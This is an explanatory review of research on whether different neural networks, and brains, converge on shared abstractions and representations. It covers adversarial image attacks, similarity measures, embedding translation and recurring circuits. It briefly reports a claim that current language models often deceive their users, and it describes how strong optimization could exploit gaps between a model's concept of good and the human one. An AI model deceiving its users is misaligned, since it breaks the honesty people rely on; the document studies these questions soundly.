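Image classifiers are a harder case because the learners have seen much the same things and appear to agree. A trained classifier will correctly label a photograph of an apple. But someone who knows its weights can create an adversarial example, a version of the photograph altered so slightly that people barely notice, which the classifier labels "toaster" with high confidence.

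To make one, the attacker calculates for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the score for "toaster", and shifts every value a little in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x))

Here x is the list of pixel values, s(x) is the score for "toaster", and ε is the largest change allowed to any value. The gradient ∇ₓ s(x) gives the effect of each pixel value on the score. To see why tiny changes are enough, suppose the score is a weighted sum of the roughly 150,000 values in a small colour photograph, and all the weights have size w, some positive and some negative. The attack changes each value by ε in the direction that raises the score, so the total increase is 150,000 · εw. The effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by only about √150,000 · εw, which is nearly 400 times less. Many real classifiers behave roughly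 like a weighted sum when the changes are small. Ordinary photographs almost never contain the one pattern of changes that adds up in this way, so tests on them do not reveal the problem.

Kulveit concludes that the classifier has learned a somewhat different abstraction from the human one. The two agree on natural images but diverge after a small amount of optimization. This happens even when the optimization isn't meant to fool the classifier, since searching for the image that the classifier rates most apple-like also produces pictures that don't look like apples to people. An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others that were trained separately, so networks can converge on something that people do not share.

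This does not contradict the theorem on natural latents, which covers only agents whose predictions match exactly. Adversarial images are so improbable under the training distribution that a classifier can be wrong about all of them while barely raising its training loss. Two concepts can therefore coincide on nearly everything a learner will encounter and still differ on inputs that a deliberate search easily finds.

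In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to bring the classifier's concepts closer to human ones. They gave it several versions of each picture at once, from sharp to very coarse, so that an attack would have to work at every scale to succeed. They also combined the predictions of several layers. Under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, they reported about 72 percent accuracy on a standard collection of small photographs with 10 classes, and about 48 percent on one with 100 classes. Ordinary classifiers get almost nothing right under such attacks.

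Kulveit is more interested in what the remaining attacks looked like. To turn a cloud into a mountain, one attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, another coloured the animal green and gave it spikes. People recognise these changes as steps towards a mountain or a dinosaur. Kulveit infers that networks trained on internet images converge on human-like concepts of elephants and mountains if their architecture forces them to treat an image the same way at every scale, a requirement that would correspond to the shark's backbone.

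The inference is too strong. Later in 2024 Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues designed attacks for this defence and removed most of its reported robustness, within the same limit on pixel changes. The standard attacks had failed largely because the defence hid the gradients they rely on. Changes too small for people to care about could still change the classifier's answer, so consistency across scales was not enough to produce the human concepts. The meaningful-looking changes suggest that this consistency moved the classifier somewhat closer to those concepts. The general point still holds, because architecture affects which concept a network forms from the same photographs.

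A defender of natural abstractions can answer that these classifiers were narrow learners. They were trained only to label still photographs, not to pick up an apple or predict where it would roll. A system that also had to do those things would benefit more from tracking the object itself. Whether the gap closes for such systems is an empirical question that experiments on small classifiers cannot settle.

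### Why agreement on human data is weak evidence

Nearly all networks that researchers compare have learned from data that people produced. People decide what to photograph, usually place it in the middle of the frame, and label it with words from their own language. Text is even further from raw physical events. Scientific data would widen the sample, but people also chose the resolution of satellite images and the categories of medical diagnosis. Networks trained on these sources may agree because their data reflects the same human choices.

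Kulveit argues that we can't tell from convergence among similar systems whether an abstraction belongs to the world or to learners under similar pressure. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose that two networks trained on human photographs would share the concept of an apple with probability 0.95 if the concept is natural, and 0.9 if it is only convergent. Finding that they share it multiplies the odds of the natural view over the convergent one by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. The same finding would be strong evidence against a third possibility, that concepts are accidents of the random seed.

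This limits what we can conclude from even very close agreement. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, Trask (2026) reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues from late November that the internal activity of different language models matches after little more than a rotation and a rescaling. Trask takes this as evidence that networks are converging on one representation of reality. But language models learn mainly from human writing, so both of Kulveit's explanations predict considerable agreement between the models.

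One commenter on Kulveit's essay doubted that the two kinds of abstraction are really distinct. The commenter argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are close to universal. A concept that every learner under those two pressures would reach is, on this view, natural in every sense that matters, even if it is described as a fact about learners. The commenter conceded that the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting if learners had to share further pressures. The commenter also expects systems with different senses to share many abstractions, with some peculiar to each.

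Kulveit also regards the pressure to compress as highly universal, so the disagreement is about whether the pressures to predict and compress are enough by themselves to produce shared abstractions. The fooled classifiers suggest that they often are not, at least for narrow systems. A learner with limited memory must drop some details, and which ones it can drop depends on which mistakes matter most for it. A bat and a camera, for example, can both compress well but keep different details. As a learner's capacity and range of tasks grow, it has to drop less, and this source of difference should shrink.

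Apart from comparisons between networks, the success of science is some evidence for the natural view. Wentworth argues in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that science could not work as it does unless the world often had good small summaries. This is weaker evidence that different learners will choose the same summaries, because the scientists who tested those summaries were all human.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

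To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to compare learners that share only the system they learn about. For example, they could train two networks with different architectures, and without human labels, on the same gearbox. One would predict its vibrations from microphone recordings, and the other would predict wear on its teeth from thermal images. Researchers could then check whether each network represents the speed and temperature of the gears.

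A concept missing from one network would prove little, but the natural view rules out a different blend of speed and temperature in each network, so finding such blends would count against it. If the abstractions are only convergent, such blends could appear, and they should shift as researchers change the sensor or the task. Researchers could also measure how much a goal must change before the concepts do. The larger the changes a concept survives, the stronger the case that it is natural.

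Researchers could also test a shared concept by searching for inputs that raise one network's estimate of the gears' speed as far as possible, then checking whether the gears really turn faster. Another commenter on Kulveit's essay proposed training one learner on the outputs of another and comparing how the two generalise, which would test whether they pick out the same pattern beyond the examples they share. If very different learners agreed in these tests, it would be much harder to attribute their agreement to similarities between them. But a positive result for gears would not establish the same for a concept such as money, which exists only among people.

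### A model's concept of good

*Convergence of abstractions* describes one way shared concepts could help make AI systems safe. If the environment determines which concepts a network learns, the network's model of the world might contain an accurate representation of human values. Developers could then build a simpler optimizing system around the network and make that representation its target. The essay calls this far from a sufficient plan, though possibly an important step in a longer one.

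Kulveit notes that the behaviour of Claude Opus 3, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, led some people to believe that training had found a general and perhaps natural abstraction of good. If they are right, letting AI systems make important decisions is less dangerous, and correcting such a system towards narrower human aims could even do harm. If the abstraction is only convergent, the model may behave well in all ordinary situations even if its concept of good only partly matches the human one. Strong optimization could then find the places where the two concepts differ, as the attack on the image classifier finds the toaster pattern. Kulveit therefore worries about following a model's initial training with more reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward. Kulveit has similar doubts about plans to have a model extend its own values step by step, but does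 not claim to know whether the abstraction is natural or only convergent.

There are reasons to doubt that good is a natural abstraction in the strong sense. The commenter who defended universal pressures also guessed that different kinds of agents would not reliably converge on it. Another pointed out that human moral instincts probably evolved in social primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members, so intelligent creatures that lived like ants might have different ones. A third distinguished instincts from concepts. People understand selfishness and selflessness without being wholly either, so a creature might understand human morality without being moved by it. This supports the possibility that an AI system could understand what people mean by good, but it also shows that understanding alone would not make the system care about it.

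In *Dialogue*, a written debate from 2026, Gabriel Alfour and the AI safety researcher known as davidad disagree about whether language models have already found a natural abstraction of good. According to davidad, the most efficient way to become strategically capable is to learn almost all human concepts and make them more coherent, and models came to grasp what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Alfour replies that neither people nor models have discovered such an abstraction. He argues that human morality works in narrow domains close to everyday experience but fails badly outside them, and that models' answers to moral questions contradict one another and depend heavily on the prompt.

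The evidence for davidad's view is hard to check. It comes largely from long conversations with models, and davidad thinks question-and-answer tests cannot measure the concept at all. Alfour objects that such conversations also change the person who has them. Both agree that current models often deceive their users, which davidad compares to a student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. This comparison makes it harder to say what behaviour would count against the claim. The gearbox experiment also has no obvious equivalent here, because all the moral writing available for training comes from humans.

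A system may not need a human concept of good to be safe. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". On that view, a mismatch is harmless if it shows up only in situations that never arise. But Kulveit worries that a system under strong optimization may search for inputs on which its concept and the human one differ, or act to create them.

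## How similar the representations of different networks are

The gearbox experiment would compare a network that takes vibration data as input with one that takes heat data. There is no obvious way to compare their internal activity, and the same problem arises with ordinary networks. The fifth neuron of one language model doesn't correspond to the fifth neuron of another, and one model may encode a sentence in 768 numbers where another uses 4,096.

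Researchers compare the representations of two networks in two ways. One is to give both networks the same inputs and measure, within each network, how similar the representations of each pair of inputs are. A thousand inputs yield a thousand-by-thousand table of similarities, however many neurons the network has, so the two networks' tables can be compared entry by entry. The other is to learn a function that predicts one network's activity from the other's and measure how accurate it is. To compare a vision network with a language model, researchers treat a picture and its caption as the same input.

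### Two measures of similarity

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures how far two networks agree about which inputs belong together. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k inputs closest to it in network X, and N_Y(i) the k inputs closest to it in network Y. For n inputs, the score is

overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where the bars stand for the number of inputs that appear in both lists. As an example, suppose that networks P, Q and R each encode five pictures with a single number.

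| Picture | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Boat | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Truck | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Car | 14 | 10 | 14 |

Take k = 1. In P, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the truck and the car, and the boat's nearest neighbour is the truck. All five pictures have the same nearest neighbours in Q, so P and Q score 1. In R, the dog and the boat are each other's nearest neighbours, but the other three pictures have the same nearest neighbours as in P, so P and R score 3/5, or 0.6.

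Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the similarities at once. One first subtracts each network's average activity. The similarity K_ij of inputs i and j in network X is then the inner product of their vectors: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. If L_ij is the same quantity in network Y, then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all i and j. The score lies between 0 and 1. When each vector is a single number, CKA is just the squared correlation between two columns of the table. It is 0.48 for P and Q and 0.99 for P and R, so the two measures disagree about which network is more like P.

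The overlap ignores distances and how everything beyond the k nearest inputs is arranged. Q reverses the order of the animals and of the vehicles, and its score doesn't drop. CKA depends mostly on the large differences between inputs, so the boat can change neighbours with almost no effect on the score. Neither measure changes if one rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales a network's activity, so neither can show what a particular neuron does.

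Both scores also need a baseline. With five pictures and k = 1, a network with randomly chosen neighbours would match P a quarter of the time. With n pictures, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1).

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks gradually recover the events behind them.

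Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using the overlap with k = 10, and counted how many of 19 standard classification tasks each model could solve. Models that solved many tasks had more similar representations than models that solved few. However, about 60 of the models were convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer, and many of these had been trained on artificial images. Part of the trend may therefore reflect differences in training data.

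More surprisingly, Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which had been trained on text alone. Agreement was highest with CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned pictures, and dropped when CLIP was trained further purely to classify images.

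The scores were low, reaching at most 0.16 out of a possible 1. With k = 10, the best-matched models therefore shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. With about a thousand pairs, unrelated models would share 0.1 by chance, for a score of 0.01. The result is clear evidence of some common structure, but most neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a sign of major differences.

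Part of the gap arises because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. When Huh and colleagues replaced short captions with more detailed ones, agreement rose. No caption could close the gap entirely, because some content exists in only one medium. Their example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys.

They offered several reasons for the convergence, among them that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few. They also worked out what the shared representation would be in an idealised world. Some networks learn by contrast: they receive pairs of observations and must tell pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the inner product of the vectors for observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

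log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If cows and grass occur together four times as often as chance predicts, it is log 4. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on sentences would both arrive at log 4, as long as each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence. Real pictures and captions do not meet this condition, so the derivation makes the hypothesis precise but does not prove it for actual models.

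### Correcting the scores for chance

Huh and colleagues chose nearest neighbours partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argued that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Their choice of measure turned out to be very important. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common.

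One reason is width, the number of entries in each vector. In a space with far more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are nearly all at right angles to one another. Each input is then similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to all the others, and two tables with that pattern match closely whatever the inputs are. For random vectors with d independent entries, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With n = 1,024 inputs, this is 0.16 for vectors of 192 entries and 0.89 for vectors of 8,192, which are about the smallest and largest widths among these models. Real activity is less evenly spread than random vectors, so the effect on real models should be smaller. Width hardly affects the overlap, because the overlap's chance level depends only on k and n.

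Comparing many layers can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model to compare with which layer of another, so they try every combination and report the highest score. There are 960 combinations for a model with 24 layers and one with 40, and even if the representations were unrelated, the highest of the 960 scores could be well above the average.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They assigned the captions to the wrong pictures at random, compared all the layers again, and recorded the best score. After many shuffles, they took as a threshold t the value that only 5 percent of such scores exceed. The calibrated score is

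max(0, (s − t) / (1 − t))

where s is the original score. If a pair of models scores 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, for example, the calibrated score is 0.20.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the families that Huh and colleagues used. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the scores rose with the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
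|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | All similarities between inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The positions of all inputs after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which inputs are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs largely disappears after calibration. The remaining correlations of about 0.4 are much weaker evidence of convergence than the raw scores. Different networks still place similar sets of inputs near a given input, including when language models are compared with sufficiently large video models, but the distances to those neighbours no longer match. A version of CKA that counts only nearby inputs showed no similarity after calibration.

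They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that different networks come to represent the same inputs near each other. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse need not hold, as P and Q show.

### Neighbours and distances

The overlap and CKA differ in two ways. The overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers all the inputs and depends on how similar they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences with a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores distances.

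Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input to every other, directly or through intermediate inputs. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. In the five-picture example, each tree is a chain along the number line. P links cat to dog, dog to boat, boat to truck and truck to car. Q shares three of these four links, and R shares all four.

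On the same 204 pairs of models, agreement between the trees remained after calibration for every pair and generally rose with model size. Across pairs, its rank correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. infer that networks converge globally as well as locally when convergence is measured by which inputs are connected rather than how far apart they are.

The tree is less independent of the nearest-neighbour measure than this suggests, because the link from any input to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree. At least half the links in any tree are therefore nearest-neighbour links, and in P three of the four are. Some of the close match between the two measures follows from how the tree is defined. Agreement about the few links that join distant groups would be stronger evidence of a shared global structure.

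To bring distances back in, they gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two networks disagree about its length:

w = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

Here d_X and d_Y are the lengths of the link in the two networks, rescaled to be comparable. A smaller τ is stricter. With τ = 1, the neighbour score kept 86 percent of its value and the tree score 83 percent. With τ = 0.1 they kept 39 and 35 percent, and with τ = 0.01 both kept less than 6 percent.

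The last figure partly reflects how strict the test is. With τ = 0.01, two lengths that differ by just 1 percent lose almost two thirds of their weight, and some drop is inevitable as τ shrinks. It is more informative that the rise with model size also flattened as the requirement became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. More capable models agree more about which inputs go together, but their agreement about exact distances improves much less. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and text models.

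### An explanation from shared attributes

Why would networks share neighbours without sharing distances? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that networks agree about which attributes an input has, but not about how much each attribute counts. They write the vector that a network f assigns to an input X as

f(X) = A · (Z ⊙ M) + η

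Z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes X has, such as "animal" or "outdoors". It depends only on the input, and only a few of its entries are ones. M lists the strength this network gives to each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the directions in which the network encodes the attributes, and η is noise from limited training.

Bangachev and colleagues prove that when a network has little noise and nearly perpendicular attribute directions, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which inputs are close together. For example, a photograph of a horse and one of a cow share many attributes, so their vectors point in similar directions and are neighbours in every such network. The exact distances can differ because each network has its own M and A.

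To test the idea, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of vectors from text, image and combined models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here with 16,384 entries. If the shared signal lies in the attributes, two models should look more similar when compared by these features than by the original vectors. Similarity was usually higher with the features, especially when one model handled images and the other text. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models of the same kind, which may encode information in similar ways that the autoencoder removes.

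If η comes from limited data, it should shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so a word that is 100 times rarer should be about 10 times noisier. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text embedding models on common English words, in groups of 500 sorted by frequency. Agreement fell for rarer words, at close to the predicted rate. Agreement still fell when they used only words that every model treats as a single token, or only nouns, verbs or adjectives.

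Under the same model, wider networks have more room for perpendicular attribute directions, and the measured dictionaries did become closer to perpendicular with width. Some of the extra similarity between wide models could therefore be real, although Gröger and colleagues treat it as an artefact. Real similarity and an artefact can coexist, because shuffling the captions estimates only the score of unrelated inputs.

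Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that pointwise mutual information is the common endpoint. The derivation applies to networks trained by contrastive learning, and its relevance to ordinary language models is unclear. It also requires vectors with a few thousand entries to reproduce the co-occurrences of billions of items, and they know of no evidence that the real co-occurrence table is simple enough for this. Their own evidence is also limited, because the models had at most 4 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current leading models, and because sparse autoencoders do not always find the same features.

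### Translating text embeddings without paired examples

A translation between two networks' vectors is normally easy to learn from inputs for which one has both vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned translations without any such paired vectors. They worked with text embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector so that search engines can find passages with similar meanings.

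Their system, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from one model and a million from another, each set computed from different texts. It maps both into a common space and from there into either model's own space. During training, it has to satisfy several conditions together:

- A separate network, which tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
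- Two texts that are similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

The system has to match the vectors by the shapes of the two clouds they form, because none of these conditions specifies which vectors correspond. One could align two star maps in the same way, without knowing the name of any star.

Jha and colleagues then tested the translations on new texts from the same source, in batches of 8,192. They translated a text's vector and checked whether the closest vector in the second model belonged to the same text. Between Granite and GTR, two models with different architectures, this worked for 99 percent of texts, compared with almost none before translation. Across all 20 combinations of source and target, the figure ranged from 82 to 100 percent. The six combinations among the three models built on BERT are weak evidence, because those models' vectors matched almost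 perfectly without translation.

The translations worked less well on unfamiliar material. On hospital records, the translation from Granite to GTR found the right text 60 percent of the time, but the one from GTR to E5 did so only 1 percent of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times for each pair of models and kept the best result.

This success need not contradict the finding that overall geometry does not converge, even though a cloud's shape is a global property. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models, while Jha and colleagues claim only that networks with the same objective and the same kind of input share a space. The translated vectors also did not match their targets exactly. Their average cosine similarity to the targets, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.74 and 0.92. That was close enough to pick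 out the right text among thousands without the geometry being the same.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, give a reason for caution about learning from shape alone. They used sparse autoencoders to align the features of different models, and found that on real data, matching the overall shape of the distributions did not match up the individual items. Pairing as little as 1 percent of the data fixed this. Their method and models differ from those of vec2vec, so this does not contradict the earlier result.

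### Networks that predict and brains that see

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks converge when they learn how a scene changes, not just when they learn from static photographs and captions. Each system had a fixed vision model that turned images into vectors, and a trainable predictor that used the current image's vectors and an action to predict the next image's vectors. The predictors had the same design, but the vision models differed. The systems learned five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and moving a rope.

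Over ten rounds of training, predictors that used the vision transformers SigLIP and MAE came to share more neighbours on most tasks with a trained reference predictor that used DINOv2, another vision transformer. Early in training, the overlap between predictors was mostly lower than the overlap between their vision models, and it often rose again as the predictors improved, so the similarity did not simply come from the vision models. The overlap did not rise steadily with longer training.

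The predictor that used ResNet, a convolutional network, stayed far from the reference. It was the least similar even in the maze, where it succeeded in 76 percent of trials, slightly more than the predictors that used larger versions of DINOv2. Its poor planning on most tasks therefore may not fully explain the difference, and architecture seems to matter even among systems that do a task about equally well.

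Li and colleagues also tested whether one predictor could use another's activity. They joined the first three layers of one to the last three of another, trained only small connecting networks between them, and measured how often the combination reached its goal. In the maze, every combination succeeded at least 72 percent of the time. On a harder task with a wall, the first half of the DINOv2 predictor combined with the second half of the SigLIP predictor succeeded in 62 percent of trials. The first half of the MAE predictor succeeded in only 2 and 0 percent of trials when combined with the second halves of the other two, although the intact MAE predictor succeeded in more than half. Similar neighbourhoods in two networks therefore do not guarantee that the later layers of one can use the output of the other's earlier layers.

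Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, studied whether different people's brain representations share a geometry. They used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times. For each person, they trained an encoder to turn the scans into vectors that kept whatever stayed the same when the person saw a photograph again. They then looked for a rotation that would turn one person's vectors into another's, using photographs that only one of the two had seen.

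The test used 515 other photographs that everyone had seen. After rotation, the closest vector in the second person's data belonged to the right photograph 78 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent by chance. This unpaired method came close to the 88 percent reached by rotations learned from shared photographs. The test is stricter than vec2vec's because a rotation preserves all distances, while vec2vec uses a more flexible translation. The correlation between two people's tables of dissimilarities was still only about 0.63. The experiment shows that people's visual responses have much in common, but all eight participants had human brains and eyes, so it does not show that an artificial network would develop the same geometry.

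Direct comparisons between models and brains give mixed results. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews many such comparisons. In an experiment by He and colleagues, people listened to stories while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The similarities between words in the recordings correlated with those in two language models at only 0.06 and 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. Such recordings are very noisy, so low values are expected. Du and colleagues found much closer agreement in behaviour. They collected 4.7 million judgements from people and two AI models about which of three objects was the odd one out, and the maps of 1,854 objects built from these judgements were strongly alike.

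### Same geometry, different content

Two networks can have a perfect similarity score even if they represent different things. For example, one network might place the twelve months on a circle, and another might do the same with the twelve hours of a clock face. If a researcher pairs January with one o'clock, February with two o'clock and so on, both the overlap and CKA are 1.

In practice, researchers pair each picture with its own caption, which rules out such arbitrary matches. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that a deeper problem remains, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state activates whenever a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog", in which case the horse caused an error, or it could mean "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case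 there was no error. A record of what activates the state fits both interpretations, and a similarity score is computed only from such records of two systems. Two vision networks might group photographs of cows in the same way because both detect cows, or because both detect green pasture.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie content to function. On these theories, what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it and on what counts as success. If a network uses a state to locate cows, and does worse when the state responds to an empty pasture, that is a reason to say the state represents cows. These theories can also apply to systems that acquired their functions through training rather than evolution.

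The objection applies to the claim that networks are converging on the structure of reality itself, but not to the more modest claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar and useful ways of organising their inputs, and perhaps a similar statistical model of whatever produced the data. Ramidi and Scharp also accept that networks share a geometry but reject the Platonic conclusion. Like Kulveit, they point out that networks may agree because the data comes from humans, and they add that the methods for producing embeddings may introduce structure of their own. The modest claim fits the calibrated results best if "similar" means that networks largely agree on which inputs are related, but agree less across different kinds of input.

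Landau and Keren's appeal to function also matters for a single network, because similarity scores don't show how it uses its representations. As the small subtraction networks illustrated, networks can share the same geometry but compute differently. A language model that subtracts column by column and one that adds up narrow rules could both place 226 − 68 close to 225 − 67, since the answers are the same, and would then look alike by either measure. To find out which method a model uses, researchers have to change parts of its activity and see how its answer changes.

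## Neurons, features and attention heads that recur across networks

A similarity score covers a whole layer, so it does not show which parts of two networks correspond. To carry an explanation from one network to another, researchers have to match individual neurons, attention heads or directions in activation space. They compare when these parts are active, how they affect the output, or both. The share of parts that match ranges from about 1% to nearly all, and much of that variation comes from the kind of part and the method of matching.

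### Neurons in image networks

Li and colleagues trained the same image classifier four times, starting from different random weights. Each network labelled between 58.6 and 58.9 percent of the test photographs correctly. They ran the same photographs through two of the networks and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the same layer of the other. They then used these correlations to pair the neurons twice, once allowing several neurons to share a partner and once giving each neuron its own.

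In the first layer, correlations ranged from about 0.3 for the worst pairs to nearly 1 for the best. Some neurons had an almost exact counterpart, while others responded to something that no single neuron in the other network detected. On average, the match was closest in the first of the five convolutional layers and poorest in the fourth. Where the two pairings disagreed, requiring each neuron to have its own partner often made the match much worse, as expected if the networks use different numbers of neurons for the same information. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share small spaces of features but not the particular neurons that span them.

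Matching neurons by eye, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four well-known image networks with different designs, along with neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. A curve detector responds to a curved edge with a particular orientation, such as the upper left part of a circle. It gets its input from neurons that detect short lines and smaller curves, which raise its activation if they fit along the arc and lower it if they point the wrong way. These findings show that certain neurons recur, but not how many do, because Olah and colleagues had picked out striking examples.

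### Induction heads

The best-known recurring part of language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a token A was followed by B and A now appears again, the head raises the score of B. Take the sequence "lamp fish red lamp", after which the model has to predict the next token. Two heads in different layers produce the answer "fish":

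1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position copies the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream. The position of "fish" now holds two facts: its own token is "fish", and the token before it was "lamp".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one. It attends most to the position whose key has the largest inner product with the query. The query here encodes "lamp", and the key at "fish" encodes "preceded by lamp", so the two match.
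3. The induction head copies "fish" from that position to the current one and raises its score.

The weights contain nothing about the particular words being completed, so the same two heads can complete pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that they can therefore work outside the training distribution, provided that the earlier part of the text is a fair guide to the later part. An induction head is thus closer to a general procedure than to a narrow rule, although it performs only one task.

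Researchers identify induction heads by what they do, regardless of layer or head number, so matches between models are easy to establish but rather loose. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* acknowledges that earlier work had used the name for a cluster of behaviours that tended to occur together. The paper also argues that, in both small and large models, these heads play a major part in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone.

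Later experiments confirmed part of this by removing the heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models had to learn the pattern of an artificial token sequence from the prompt. With the output of all induction heads set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. Removing an equal number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters also became much worse but stayed above chance, so something else must have contributed in that model.

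Many models may form the same mechanism because training constrains how their weights can change. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal version of the task. They proved that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however many weights there are, and found that three of these account for the appearance of the induction head. This leaves the random seed little room to produce a different mechanism in this setting, but it is unknown whether full-sized models are as tightly constrained. In the simplified transformer, the training time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

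Larger circuits are harder to match, even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also explains another version. One of the four tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 136 pairs of versions in three models, circuits often failed to transfer. The median overlap, measured as the share of all connections in either circuit that appear in both, was 45 percent for pairs that failed in both directions and not much higher, 54 percent, for pairs that transferred in both directions. An overlap of about half between two networks' circuits for the same task therefore doesn't show that the networks differ, because two wordings of the task can produce as large a gap within one network.

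*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that if a model trained on medical records contains a circuit for predicting a disease, one should retrain the model from several seeds and check that the circuit reappears before treating it as a discovery about the disease.

### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how many individual neurons recur across five copies, differing only in random seed, of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They recorded every neuron's activations over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they then found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

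With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation may be fairly high even if the networks have no special neurons in common. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons of each layer with random mixtures of them. The score of neuron i is the difference between the two results, averaged over the other copies:

excess(i) = average over copies of [max r(i, neuron) − max r(i, random mixture)]

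Here r is the correlation. If a neuron's best counterparts correlate with it at 0.8 on average and the best random mixtures at 0.2, its excess is 0.6. They counted neurons with an excess above 0.5 as universal, while noting that no threshold is right in principle. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, just over 1 percent. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and about 4 percent in the smallest GPT-2.

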